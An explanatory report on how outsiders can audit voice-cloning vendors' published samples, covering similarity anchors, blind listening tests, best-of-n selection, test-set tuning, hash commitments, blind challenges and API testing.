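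Even when several scorers agree, an auditor who relies on them can miss a difference that listeners hear. For XTTS, listeners rated the clones of the first group less similar, at 43 out of 100 against 55, but none of the three models scored them lower. The cause is uncertain because the listening test used only four speakers from each group and the groups came from different collections.

### Other recordings and anchors

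The auditor should next compare each clone with recordings of the speaker that the voice model did not receive. If the score falls sharply, the clone may have copied the noise, channel or speaking style of its reference clip. In the Seed-TTS Eval set, the speaker's own recording of the target text works well for this comparison because it contains the same words as the clone. A vendor that recruits its own speakers would have to publish extra recordings of them.

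A fall is only meaningful beside anchors, which are scores for genuine pairs of known speakers. One anchor comes from two recordings of the same person and the other from recordings of different people. The auditor can then place the clones between them:

position = (clone score − different-speaker score) / (same-speaker score − different-speaker score)

A position of 0 means that the clones are no closer to the speaker than strangers are, and 1 means that they are as close as another genuine recording. In the Turkish study *Synthetic Twins*, voices unrelated to the speaker scored 0.12 on ECAPA-TDNN and genuine pairs scored 0.70. Clones from XTTS-v2 scored 0.55 and those from VoxCPM2 scored 0.65, which gives positions of 0.74 and 0.91. Positions also make it easier to compare scorers that use different scales.

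The choice of anchors can distort the result. *Synthetic Twins* had no record of which recordings shared a speaker, so it used ECAPA-TDNN to find the closest match and kept only pairs that scored at least 0.60. Its same-speaker anchor is therefore probably too high, which makes the clones look worse. The lower anchor came from a few stock voices, and strangers of the same gender, age and accent would probably score higher.

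Anchors should match the clones in length and style as well. Ozkose and colleagues report that genuine speech scored 0.894 and VoxCPM2 0.881 over the whole test, but on short sentences VoxCPM2 scored slightly higher, with 0.830 against 0.827. Style can have a larger effect. The voice-actor study cites a test of ten actresses in which an embedding model's error rate was 2.6% when both recordings used the same character style and 25.1% when the styles differed.

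### A blind listening test

Only listeners can test the claim that people hear the same voice, and they need the recordings but not the model. In a simple test, listeners hear two clips and judge whether they come from the same speaker. One clip is always genuine. The other is a clone, a second genuine recording of the same person, or a recording of a stranger with a similar voice. The order is random, and neither the listeners nor the person running the session knows which kind of pair is playing.

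The test needs genuine pairs as a baseline because listeners reject some of those too. A 59% acceptance rate for clones looks poor on its own but much better if listeners accept only 69% of the genuine pairs, as in VIPBench. The auditor should match the clips for loudness and sampling rate so that listeners can't identify the clones by sound quality. Requiring headphones and including attention checks, as Minixhofer and colleagues did, also helps.

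A small test can easily miss a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 69% and 59% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.10² ≈ 357

independent answers for each kind of pair. The real number is higher, because answers from one listener or about one speaker tend to be alike. Twenty listeners who each judge 20 clones would give 400 answers, which is a reasonable minimum if the clones cover many speakers.

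If listeners reject clones that every scorer places near the genuine anchor, the auditor should trust the listeners on what people hear and look for a cause such as accent or rhythm. If listeners accept clones that the scorers place far below that anchor, the scores may reflect traces of synthesis that people don't notice. Familiarity could change either result, so a vendor's claim that its clones fool a speaker's friends or colleagues needs a test with people who know the voice.

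Yang and colleagues point out that to compare two vendors, the auditor has to put both sets of clones in the same test. Published recordings make this possible for a withheld model, even years after the vendor has replaced it.

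## Could the released samples be better than the model's usual output?

Yes, and recomputing the score won't reveal it. If a vendor generates eight versions of each clip and publishes the best one, an outsider can reproduce the reported score exactly, but a customer who generates each clip once will get worse results. The same problem arises if the vendor leaves out failures, tunes its settings on the test sentences, or makes the samples with a different model from the one it sells. Developers have done several of these things openly and for good reasons, and their published results show how much each practice can change a score.

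### The arithmetic of keeping the best attempt

Best-of-n selection means generating n versions of a sample and keeping the one that scores best. It works because the random choices in many cloning models give each attempt a different score. Suppose that attempts at one clip have an average similarity of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and that they follow a normal distribution. The best of eight attempts is at or below some value x only if all eight are, so

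P(best ≤ x) = F(x)⁸,

where F(x) is the chance that a single attempt scores x or less. The average of this distribution is 1.42 standard deviations above the average for one attempt:

0.65 + 1.42 × 0.04 ≈ 0.71.

A single attempt scores that high only about 8% of the time. More attempts raise the expected score further, but each one adds less than the one before:

| Attempts per clip | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best similarity |
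|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.697 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.707 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.780 |

The last rows depend heavily on the normal distribution, which real scores may not follow so far from the mean.

The gain is much smaller if the vendor selects a whole run of the test instead of individual clips. Over 1,088 clips, the average similarity of a run has a standard deviation of 0.04 / √1,088, or 0.0012, so the best of eight runs would score about 0.002 higher than a typical one. Word error rates vary more between runs. For PatientDesk's Antalia-2 Mini, the standard deviation was about 0.13 points, so the best of eight runs would be about 0.19 points below the average, which is a large improvement for a model with an error rate of 1.09%.

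An auditor who receives one recording per item can't detect the selection from the spread of scores. Choosing the best of eight attempts narrows the variation between attempts from 0.04 to about 0.024, but differences between speakers hide this change. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, the total spread falls only from 0.089 to 0.084, and the auditor doesn't know what the spread would have been without selection.

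### Selection in published tests

The developers of VALL-E's successor reported scores for one attempt and for the best of five side by side in *VALL-E 2* (2024). They cloned LibriSpeech speakers who were absent from the training data. When they selected, they kept the attempt with the fewest word errors, provided that its similarity was above 0.3:

| Model | SIM, one attempt | SIM, best of five | WER, one attempt | WER, best of five |
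|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E, retrained | 0.633 | 0.676 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| VALL-E 2 | 0.643 | 0.687 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| VALL-E 2, fastest version | 0.566 | 0.616 | 4.2% | 1.0% |

Selecting from several attempts hides much of the difference in reliability between the models. VALL-E made about twice as many word errors as VALL-E 2 on a single attempt, but the two were nearly equal after selection. Someone who chose the fastest version for its 1.0% error rate after selection would get a rate of 4.2% in ordinary use.

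*VALL-E 2* also reports the best score on each measure separately, which raises the model's similarity to 0.691 and lowers its word error rate to 0.6%. The two scores can come from different recordings of the same sentence, so a vendor that released one recording per sentence might be unable to reproduce both.

The gain from 0.643 to 0.691 implies a standard deviation of about 0.041 between attempts, because the best of five attempts is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The 0.04 in the example is therefore realistic for this model. On VCTK, a collection of recordings of speakers with a wide range of accents, the same calculation gives 0.057 for clones made from three-second clips.

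In *Reproduce-and-Improve*, LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open AI models and datasets, describes a best-of-eight test in which the cloning model MOSS-8B imitated 25 emotional performances. Classifiers described the emotion in each clip with 42 numbers, and LAION measured the cosine similarity between the clone's numbers and the reference's. With the most random of three sampling settings, the similarity averaged 0.792 over all takes and 0.887 over the selected ones. This gain of 0.095 is larger than the 0.057 in the example, which suggests that emotional delivery varies more between takes than the example's voice similarity does.

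LAION reports average speaker similarity only for the selected takes, 0.673 under one selection rule and 0.701 under another, so the test doesn't show how much selection raised the average. But a single attempt can be unreliable. For one reference clip, three of the takes had similarities of 0.753, 0.564 and 0.106.

Selection reliably improves only the score that the vendor selects on. For another reference clip, both of LAION's rules chose a take with a speaker similarity of just 0.173, although another take reached 0.523. The chosen take had no word errors, while the other had a word error rate of 55%. If a vendor selects on a score whose correlation with similarity is 0.5, and both scores are normally distributed, the expected gain in similarity is half what it would be from selecting on similarity itself, or about 0.03 (0.5 × 1.42 × 0.04). A vendor whose staff choose the clips they like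 best could therefore raise the average similarity without computing it.

Making many attempts also takes little computing time. LAION's *MOSS-8B LGT best-of-N* describes a larger experiment that ranked attempts by word accuracy and two learned measures of how natural they sound. The best of 100 attempts scored 0.788 on average, the best of 1,000 scored 0.926, and the score was still rising at the end. On one graphics processor, each clip took about 2 seconds to generate and 1.3 seconds to transcribe. At that speed, making and scoring eight attempts for each of 1,088 test items would take about eight hours.

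### Dropped failures and automatic retries

Leaving out bad clips usually raises average similarity less than keeping the best of several attempts does. If the similarity scores across a test are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, dropping the worst tenth of clips raises the average by about 0.016. The effect on word error rate can be much larger, as in the earlier example of two silent clips.

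An auditor should ask about missing clips, though they aren't always failures. LAION's best-of-eight test used 25 performances and three sampling settings, with eight takes of each performance at each setting. That should give 600 clips, but LAION lists 558, which is 42 fewer. If a vendor's release had a similar gap, the result could depend on what happened to the missing clips.

An automatic retry replaces a failure instead of dropping it. PatientDesk's checks and retries lowered the word error rate of Alania-2 from 1.51% to 1.44%, or about eight fewer errors in 11,751 words. Saygili and colleagues say that differences of a tenth of a point are within the spread between readings, so the improvement could be chance. The test also used a built-in voice, and clones may fail more often. In an early version of the company's cloning service, the model skipped 21.9% of the words in a test of 200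 clips. Using the reference clip differently and adding the automatic checks reduced this to 1.7%, but the test didn't measure the two changes separately.

A score that includes retries fairly describes a service that always retries. PatientDesk's service sometimes doesn't, because it sends a piece of audio unchecked if waiting would interrupt playback. Customers could therefore get more errors at busy times than the benchmark suggests.

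Retries also help only with errors that vary between attempts. Selection removed most of VALL-E's word errors, so many of them must have been random. But Saygili and colleagues found that 70.3% of Antalia-2 Mini's word errors are in sentences that it got wrong in all three readings. Some of these errors come from the recognizer, but generating the sentences again would probably fix few of them.

### Settings tuned on the test sentences

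A vendor can also publish the first attempt at every sentence and still get an unusually good score if it chose the model's settings by testing them on those sentences. PatientDesk did this with Antalia-2 Mini. Saygili and colleagues disclose it and call the results "optimistic by selection".

PatientDesk added one of the settings in response to errors on the benchmark. The model sometimes merged two identical sounds, so that *o olumsuz* sounded like *olumsuz*, and the added rule makes the second sound longer. It lowered the word error rate on the benchmark from 1.013% to 0.970%. On 500 other sentences, where digits and foreign names caused many more errors, the rate fell from 6.12% to 6.02%, but nearly all of that improvement came from one of three seeds. Neither result clearly shows that the rule helps.

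Chance can produce gains of this size. The average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.075 points. If a developer tries five equally good settings and keeps the best, the measured error rate for that setting will be about 1.16 × 0.075, or 0.09 points, below its true value, assuming the errors in the five averages are independent. That is twice the benefit PatientDesk measured for the rule.

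Tuning the model's settings on the test sentences can't be detected from the recordings, because they are the model's output at its normal settings. The usual precaution is to choose the settings on one set of sentences and report the score on another. An outsider who has only the samples has to trust that the vendor did this.

### Sound processing and model versions

Some software improves the recording after the model has generated it, and such processing conceals a defect in Antalia-2 Mini. The larger model that generated its training audio often mispronounced the first word of a clip if the word began with *ö*, and the small model learned the same error. PatientDesk's software therefore makes the model generate an "ee" sound before such a word, then cuts that sound from the recording. On four affected benchmark sentences, each read three times, the recognizer identified 5 of 12 first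 words correctly without the extra sound and 12 of 12 with it. The test without the sound used an earlier version of the model, so another change to the model may explain part of the improvement.

Listeners who heard only the finished recordings would have no reason to suspect the defect. Customers who use PatientDesk's software get the same correction, but a developer who runs the model with other software may not. The correction can also cause new errors. When Saygili and colleagues applied it to every clip in a set of 84 new sentences, the recognizer transcribed *Jöle* as *göle* in some readings, so they restricted the correction to words that begin with *ö* or *ı*.

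Processing the audio can also raise an automatic quality score without changing the model. Antalia-2 Mini's predicted MOS ranged from 3.16 to 3.25 across four equalizer settings, which adjust the balance of bass and treble. PatientDesk chose a setting that sounded better to its staff, even though it lowered the score. Processing doesn't always have much effect on the average score, though. LAION scored 12,923 clips with and without a speech restoration program, and the average was 0.343 both times.

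The name of a service can cover several different systems, and PatientDesk replaced Alania-2's model after the reported tests. The company's public results now have three rows for the Alania-2 API, each with the voice and date:

| Voice and test date | Word error rate | Predicted MOS |
|---|---|---|
| F1, 7 October | 1.44% | 3.67 |
| Lina, 12 October | 1.25% | 3.66 |
| Öncel, 12 October | 1.15% | 3.52 |

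The rows differ in both voice and model version, so they don't show which caused the improvement. When Saygili and colleagues rank the systems, they use the best Alania-2 voice for each measure (Öncel for word errors and F1 for predicted MOS). They disclose this, but a reader who saw only "Alania-2: 1.15%, 3.67" would expect customers to have a voice with both scores, and no such voice exists.

### Test speakers in the training data

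A good zero-shot score is weaker evidence if the test speakers were in the training data. The English items in Seed-TTS Eval come from Common Voice, which anyone can download and train on. The test speakers also recorded the target texts, so a model's training data may include the same person reading the exact test sentence.

A developer can remove the test speakers from the training data, as VALL-E 2's developers did. Outsiders can rarely confirm this for a withheld model, because the vendor usually withholds the training data too. Whether or not the speakers were removed, the recordings would be genuine output, and recomputing their score would give the reported value.

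Research on speech recognizers suggests that overlap between training and test speakers doesn't always matter. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) studied VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. In the public version, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training part. The researchers found signs that models had adapted to the test about as often for speakers who were only in the test part as for those in both parts. But overlap could help a cloning model more, because it has to reproduce the differences between voices that a recognizer has to ignore.

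### When a model learns the benchmark

Lebryk and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI wanted to know whether speech recognizers score well partly because they have learned the quirks of a particular benchmark, which they call benchmark optimization. They looked for cases where the benchmark's correct answer doesn't follow from the audio, since a model that only transcribes the audio should often be marked wrong on those.

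VoxPopuli has many such cases because its transcripts contain errors. For example, speakers often begin with "Thank you, Mr President", but the transcripts leave out "Thank you". To find these errors, Lebryk and colleagues looked for places where four accurate speech recognizers all disagreed with the official transcript in the same way. They found 1,113 places, and 93% of these also appeared in corrections by human annotators.

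They then tested 11 open recognizers. The six with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, from 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the transcript errors. No recognizer with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced more than 10%. The recognizers that appeared best were therefore the most likely to write something the speaker didn't say.

In another test, the researchers silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, some leading models still wrote the correct number in 30% to 40% of cases. Context could explain some of these correct guesses, but several models made fewer of them, as a share of cases, on audiobooks that volunteers recorded after the models' training ended.

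The models seem to recognize the benchmark partly by its sound. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a post by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird published with the AI platform Hugging Face, gives the example of a speaker saying "Thank you, Mr President". Six of the 11 models left out "Thank you" when transcribing the original recording, and five left it out when a clone of the same speaker read the sentence. Only one left it out with a clone of a Parliament speaker recorded more recently, and none did with a generic synthetic voice. Hugging Face has since added a "Benchmark fitting" tab to its speech recognition leaderboard.

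The study doesn't establish how the models acquired this behavior. Developers may have trained them on similar data or repeatedly kept the versions that scored best. Voice-cloning developers also compare their models on a few public tests, so their models could acquire the same behavior, although the study didn't test any cloning models.

The results matter to anyone who uses a recognizer to score clones. If a clone of a LibriSpeech speaker skips a number, a recognizer that has adapted to LibriSpeech might fill it in and hide the error. Whisper large-v3, which the Seed-TTS protocol uses for English, was one of the 11 models but not one of the six that often reproduced transcript errors. That makes it a safer choice than a recognizer picked for its low error rate on the same benchmark.

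### Choosing which model's score to publish

A vendor can apply best-of-n selection to whole models as well as recordings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores chatbots by having people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Some companies tested several private versions before a release, and only the version they released appeared on the public leaderboard. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, before it released Llama 4.

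To see how much chance contributes, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the website, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. This is correct, and a 17-point difference is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 21 points. But choosing the higher score exploits this noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average.

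The two sides also disagree about how much testing many versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated this and report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. By the same arithmetic as for cloned clips, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, and the second only 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the result. Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

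LMArena also argues that testing many versions helps companies find their best model, which benefits users. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real. The rest comes from luck and should disappear as people cast new votes on the released model. Released voice samples don't get this correction, because nobody adds new recordings to the set. And if the vendor selected the best takes from one model, rather than the best of several models, customers get none of the improvement unless the product makes the same selection for them.

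Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. They also note that the ranked version may not be the one available through the company's API.

### Publishing every clip and every attempt

If a vendor releases a recording for every item on a public test list, an auditor can check that none is missing. This stops the vendor from leaving out difficult speakers or failed clips. The vendor could still make eight attempts at each item and release only the best, and the auditor couldn't tell from the count because the set would still have one recording per item.

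Publishing every attempt with its seed lets the auditor average all the attempts to estimate the model's usual performance, and calculate the gain from selection instead of assuming a standard deviation. Eight attempts at each of 1,088 items would make 8,704 recordings, a large but manageable release.

Outsiders can't tell whether the released samples are all the attempts. A vendor could generate 100 versions of each clip, keep the best eight and label them as seeds 1 to 8. The audio contains no sign of which seed produced it, so only someone with the model can check the labels.

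Schuhmann (2026) reports in *Directing a speech model* that a related LAION voice model produced byte-for-byte identical audio when run twice with the same seed. An auditor with access to the model could therefore check the published files very precisely by regenerating a few recordings and comparing them.

A mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean that the vendor lied, because a seed reliably reproduces a recording only if everything else stays the same. PatientDesk once found that its server could reuse stored calculations from the ordinary model when a customer requested a fine-tuned voice. In a test, all three recordings made this way differed from those made without the stored calculations. Anyone who tried to reproduce such a recording from its seed and weights alone would have failed.

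### Committing to the files before scoring

A vendor could also replace recordings after seeing how they score. It can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the files first. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code, and its design is meant to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same code. A commitment to a set of recordings could work like this:

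1. The vendor computes the hash of every recording and lists the hashes beside the item identifiers.
2. It computes the hash of the list and publishes that single code with a date.
3. Someone scores the recordings.
4. The vendor releases the recordings and the list.
5. The auditor computes all the hashes again and compares them.

If the vendor has replaced even one recording, the new file's hash won't match the list. If the vendor has also edited the list, the list's hash won't match the published hash. Harmless changes, such as saving a file in another format, also change the hash, so the vendor has to keep the original files.

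The commitment is only useful if the vendor makes it before scoring the recordings. A vendor can score its recordings in private, replace the ones that score badly and then publish the hash, and every later check will succeed. The commitment works better when the vendor doesn't know how the auditor will score the files. For example, the auditor could wait for the hash before naming a second embedding model, so the vendor can't pick clips that score well on it.

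The vendor could also publish hashes for ten different sets and later reveal only the best one. A public register of all its commitments would expose this if the vendor had to explain any set it didn't release. The proposed ban on withdrawing scores from Chatbot Arena follows the same principle.

### Recording which model made the samples

A hash can't show where a recording came from, because it is calculated only from the file's contents. The hash is the same whether the file came from the advertised model, a competitor's model or a person reading the sentence into a microphone. A matching hash and a reliable date prove that the file existed by that date and hasn't changed since, but not what happened before then.

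The cloning method can affect the score more than selecting the best samples. PatientDesk's fine-tuned clones had an average similarity 0.113 higher than its instant clones. If a vendor presented fine-tuned clones as instant ones, a gap of that size would raise the score about twice as much as keeping the best of eight attempts did in the earlier example. An auditor with only the files could not reliably detect this.

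In a version record, the vendor states which model it used. The record should identify the weights, the settings, and any retries or sound processing. This prevents honest mistakes, such as comparing Alania-2's October results with output from whatever version the service runs today. It also makes a false claim more specific, and so easier to disprove later. But the record is still the vendor's own statement, and a vendor could attach it to recordings from any source.

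The vendor can strengthen the record by publishing a hash of the model's weights as well. This prevents the vendor from substituting a different model if an auditor gets access later, although it doesn't connect the weights to the recordings. To test that connection, the auditor could check the weights against the hash, run the model with the recorded seeds and software, and compare the new audio with the released files. Identical audio would be very strong evidence that this model can produce those recordings. If no auditor has access, the vendor would need a cryptographic proof of the computation itself, which is much harder to provide than a hash of its result.

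## What do released samples leave unknown, and which tests would show it?

Even if a vendor didn't pick the best takes, and a customer would get the same quality from the same clips and texts, the samples cover only certain speakers, texts and recording conditions. They also reveal almost nothing about the service around the model. An outsider can fill most of these gaps without the weights, as long as someone runs the model on inputs the outsider chose.

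| What the samples leave unknown | A test that would show it |
|---|---|
| How the model handles noisy, very long or foreign-language reference clips | Different clips of the same speakers, with the texts unchanged |
| How it handles long or messy texts | New texts in the same voices |
| How the clones survive compression and telephone lines | Compressing the released samples, which doesn't require the model |
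| Whether some accents, ages or languages get worse clones | Many speakers from each group, with their genuine recordings as a baseline |
| Whether the service checks consent, refuses abuse and marks its audio | Attempts to break the rules through the service itself |

### New conditions

Jin and colleagues built the RVCBench benchmark to measure how much voice cloning deteriorates in less than ideal conditions. They made 14,370 test items with 204 speakers from eight public sources, and paired clips and texts in new combinations so that the same pairs were less likely to be in the models' training data. The 18 evaluations change the reference clip, the text or the language, or process the clone afterwards. All 18 models in the main results are open, so the scores can't be applied to a withheld model, but they show which conditions are worth testing.

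Jin and colleagues mixed ten kinds of background noise, such as a car or a cafeteria, into the reference clips. Word error rates barely changed for about half of the models and rose by varying amounts for the rest. The researchers also added a second speaker to the clips, at levels from 10 decibels quieter than the target speaker to 5 decibels louder. Every model's similarity and predicted naturalness fell as the second voice got louder.

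Saygili and colleagues found that PatientDesk's Alania-2 skipped 29% to 49% of the words when background noise was 12 decibels below the speech, or about a sixteenth of its power. Samples made only from clean clips would not show this. In the test of the improved cloning service, some references contained echo, music, noise or MP3 compression. The model skipped 1.7% of the words overall, but 0.18% on the clean references. A vendor that published only the clones from clean references would therefore show about a tenth of the overall error, even if every sample were genuine.

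A clip can also be too long. With four speakers, Alania-2's average similarity rose from 0.56 for a 5-second clip to between 0.64 and 0.67 for 20 to 30 seconds. Beyond 30 seconds the model broke down. Its character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, was 47% with a 60-second clip and 90% with 120 seconds. PatientDesk's service avoids this by choosing 20 seconds from any longer upload. Someone who licensed the model without the service would have to discover the limit themselves, and they couldn't detect it from clones made from 10-second clips.

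Alania-2 is also weak when the reference clip and the text are in different languages. When it produced Turkish speech from English recordings, its average similarity was 0.41, while a larger model that PatientDesk had adapted with the same data scored 0.64. Saygili and colleagues measured this before Alania-2's last stage of training, so the finished model may do somewhat better. A film-dubbing company, which needs to clone voices across languages, would learn little from released samples of Turkish speakers reading Turkish.

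Other models vary widely in how well they clone voices across languages, and good results within each language don't guarantee good results between them. In RVCBench, Higgs TTS 3 had a similarity of 0.56 on English audiobooks and 0.63 on Chinese speech, but only 0.30 when cloning between English and Mandarin. CosyVoice 2 scored 0.58, 0.72 and 0.65 on the same three tests.

The benchmark also shows how hard it is to compare languages with automatic scores. These are results for five models on English recordings from VCTK and on a collection of Mandarin speech:

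| Model | SIM, English | SIM, Mandarin | WER, English | WER, Mandarin | Predicted MOS, English | Predicted MOS, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1% | 13% | 4.30 | 2.92 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 2% | 15% | 4.21 | 2.68 |
| F5-TTS | 0.54 | 0.70 | 2% | 42% | 4.09 | 1.85 |
| FishSpeech | 0.43 | 0.61 | 3% | 47% | 4.27 | 2.90 |
| Higgs Audio | 0.52 | 0.58 | 19% | 78% | 4.16 | 2.72 |

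Some of the increase in error rates and drop in predicted ratings probably comes from the scoring, although Jin and colleagues interpret both as a loss of robustness outside English. UTMOS, which predicts the MOS ratings, was trained on English speech. To count word errors, the researchers used a mid-sized version of Whisper and a program that divides Chinese text into words, and both can make mistakes. An auditor should score genuine Mandarin recordings the same way before attributing the change to the models.

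Results on messy text need similar caution. Jin and colleagues asked a language model to write passages with features such as typos, fragments of other languages and strings of symbols, and word error rates rose for most of the models tested. But there is no agreed way to read a string of hash signs aloud, and the passages were meant to be 120 to 200 words long, far longer than the usual VCTK sentence. The test therefore does not separate the effect of the symbols from the effect of length.

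Length alone also causes word errors, and every model the researchers tested on long passages drifted further from the sound of genuine speech. A service can reduce the errors by splitting the text, but splitting causes other problems. When PatientDesk had Alania-2 continue each piece from the end of the previous one, the character error rate fell, but the voice drifted from piece to piece and similarity dropped by 0.058 to 0.074. The company went back to using the original reference for every piece.

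An auditor can test for drift by requesting several minutes of speech and comparing the beginning with the end. People should do some of the listening, because when Hume AI compared speech-language models with trained human raters, they agreed most on clear questions such as pronunciation and least on open-ended ones, including whether a voice kept a consistent identity.

Compression is the one condition here that anyone can test on released samples, because it happens after the model has finished. Jin and colleagues put clones through MP3, AAC and Opus compression and a simulated telephone line. All the settings distorted the sound and reduced a measure of intelligibility, and the telephone line generally distorted it most. Testing the effect of compressing the reference clip, however, requires a new run of the model.

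### Blind challenges

In a blind challenge, organizers choose the inputs and entrants return audio. A vendor can take part without giving anyone its model.

Since 2005, the Blizzard Challenge has withheld its test sentences until teams have had time to build their voices. The speech researchers Alan Black and Keiichi Tokuda started it to compare synthesis methods on common data. The organizers give every team the same recordings of a speaker and weeks to build a voice from them. They then release the test sentences, and teams typically have about a week to send back the audio. The rules forbid teams from correcting individual sentences by hand.

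Listeners rate the recordings for naturalness and for similarity to the original speaker. They also transcribe nonsense sentences, so they can't guess a missing word from context. The test includes genuine recordings without labeling them. The published results identify systems by letter, which makes a poor result less embarrassing for the team that entered, but customers can't match a letter to a product unless the team reveals it.

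A standard Blizzard task is closer to fine-tuning than to zero-shot cloning, since teams often receive hours of speech from one person. To test zero-shot cloning, organizers would send short clips of new, consenting speakers together with the texts. The clips would need to be short because an entrant with plenty of audio could easily pass off fine-tuned clones as zero-shot ones. PatientDesk's fine-tuned clones, for example, need at least a minute of speech but take less than five minutes to make.

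An entrant can still select its best attempts before the deadline. At the speed of LAION's selection experiment, making and transcribing eight attempts at each of 100 texts would take 44 minutes on one graphics processor. A short deadline is more useful against hand editing.

Organizers should publish a hash of the texts and scoring rules before the entries arrive, so that they can't later switch to rules that favour a friend or sponsor. They should also hold back other recordings of each speaker for scoring.

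A vendor can still submit audio from a better model than the one it sells, or decline to enter if it expects to do badly.

### How many fresh clips are enough?

An auditor can use fresh clips to check whether the released samples were a fair guide. Suppose that the released clips have an average similarity of 0.70 and the fresh ones 0.66, with 100 clips in each set and a standard deviation of 0.08 between clips. The standard error of the difference is

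√(0.08² / 100 + 0.08² / 100) ≈ 0.011.

The 95% interval for the drop is 0.04 ± 0.022, or about 0.02 to 0.06, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The number of clips needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.08² / drop².

| True drop in similarity | Clips needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 |
| 0.03 | 112 |
| 0.02 | 251 |
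| 0.01 | 1,004 |

These numbers hold only if the clips are independent, which they aren't if the same people appear repeatedly. Suppose each set has ten clips from each of ten speakers, with different speakers in the two sets, and half the variance comes from differences between speakers. The standard error then rises from 0.011 to about 0.027, and the drop of 0.04 is no longer convincing. A hundred speakers per set with one clip each would be much better. Jin and colleagues allow for this when they estimate the uncertainty of a score by drawing speakers at random, with all their recordings.

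Measuring word error rate takes more speech than measuring speaker similarity. A hundred ten-word sentences contain 1,000 words, so a model with a 2% error rate makes about 20 errors. Even if the errors were independent, the count would typically vary by about 4.5, which shifts the error rate by 0.45 percentage points, too much to distinguish a 2% model from a 1.5% one.

A lower score on new test items can have several causes, and the auditor can narrow them down by including some of the original items in the new test. Suppose the released clips score 0.70, newly generated clips for the same items score 0.69, and clips for new speakers score 0.61. The released clips were then close to typical for their inputs, and nearly all of the drop comes from the new speakers. Their recordings may be noisier, or the original speakers may have been in the model's training data. If the new clips for the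 original items also scored 0.61, selective release of the better clips or a change of model would be more likely.

### Groups of speakers

An average score can be respectable even when some speakers get poor clones. If 90 speakers average 0.70 and the other ten average 0.45, the overall average is 0.675. An auditor with recordings labelled by group can calculate each group's average, but released samples seldom include enough speakers from any one group to do this.

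In RVCBench, Jin and colleagues grouped VCTK speakers by accent, with 12 accents in all. Clones of speakers with Indian accents had the greatest average distortion compared with genuine recordings. But the Australian, British, New Zealand and Welsh groups each had just one speaker, so the researchers warn against ranking accents from these results.

One study found no clear effect of age, but its oldest group was everyone aged 30 or over, so it could not show a difference between people of 35 and 75. For almost all models, clones of men were closer to the genuine sound than clones of women. Similarity and word errors differed much less between the sexes, so an auditor who checked only these usual scores might miss the difference.

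A proper comparison between accents needs many more speakers. If speakers' average similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, detecting a gap of 0.05 between two accents takes about 40 speakers of each. Twelve accents would therefore need around 480 speakers, more than twice the number in all of RVCBench.

Vendors' demonstrations are much smaller. Synthesia, which makes AI video avatars, reports that listeners preferred its EXPRESS-Voice model for matching speakers' identity and accent in blind comparisons with 17 native and non-native English speakers. Its page lets visitors compare five models' clones of ten speakers with the speakers' own readings of the same sentence. This is a good way to hear whether a clone keeps a Scottish or Polish accent, but the page has only one sentence per speaker and usually one speaker per accent, all chosen by Synthesia.

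Scoring tools can also be more accurate for some groups than for others, so each group needs its own baseline. Suppose a speech recognizer has an error rate of 2% on genuine speech from one group and 8% on genuine speech from another. If the rates on cloned speech are 3% and 9%, cloning has added one point in both groups, and the rest of the gap between them comes from the recognizer. If the rates are instead 3% and 4%, the second group's result looks like an improvement, but the model may have replaced the speakers' accent with one that the recognizer transcribes more accurately. Listeners who share the speakers' accent could tell whether the clones preserve it.

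### Testing through an API

An API lets an outsider choose the speakers and texts without organizing a challenge or waiting for the vendor to enter one. Le Fil IA's *Meilleures API de clonage vocal en 2026* (2026), an automated French summary of an article from the technology site MarkTechPost, lists prices from $12.50 per million characters for Inworld to $100 for ElevenLabs' Eleven v3. At those prices, a hundred texts of 100 characters each would cost between 13 cents and one dollar, which is less than the cost of finding speakers who consent.

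The MarkTechPost test shows why it is hard to treat vendors equally. It used a ten-second clip and the same two sentences for seven vendors, but gave Hume a longer clip because its service requires at least 15 seconds. ElevenLabs got ten seconds, though it recommends one to two minutes for its instant clones. Auditors should test with identical clips to compare the services under one condition, and with clips of the recommended length to see what each can do for a customer who follows the instructions. They should report which results came from which test.

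The vendor still controls everything behind the API and can replace the model at any time, as PatientDesk did with Alania-2. PatientDesk's service also falls back to an instant clone of the same person if the extra weights for a fine-tuned voice are faulty, as Saygili and colleagues explain. This helps customers who need the audio immediately, but a tester who didn't know about it could record the instant clone's score as the fine-tuned clone's.

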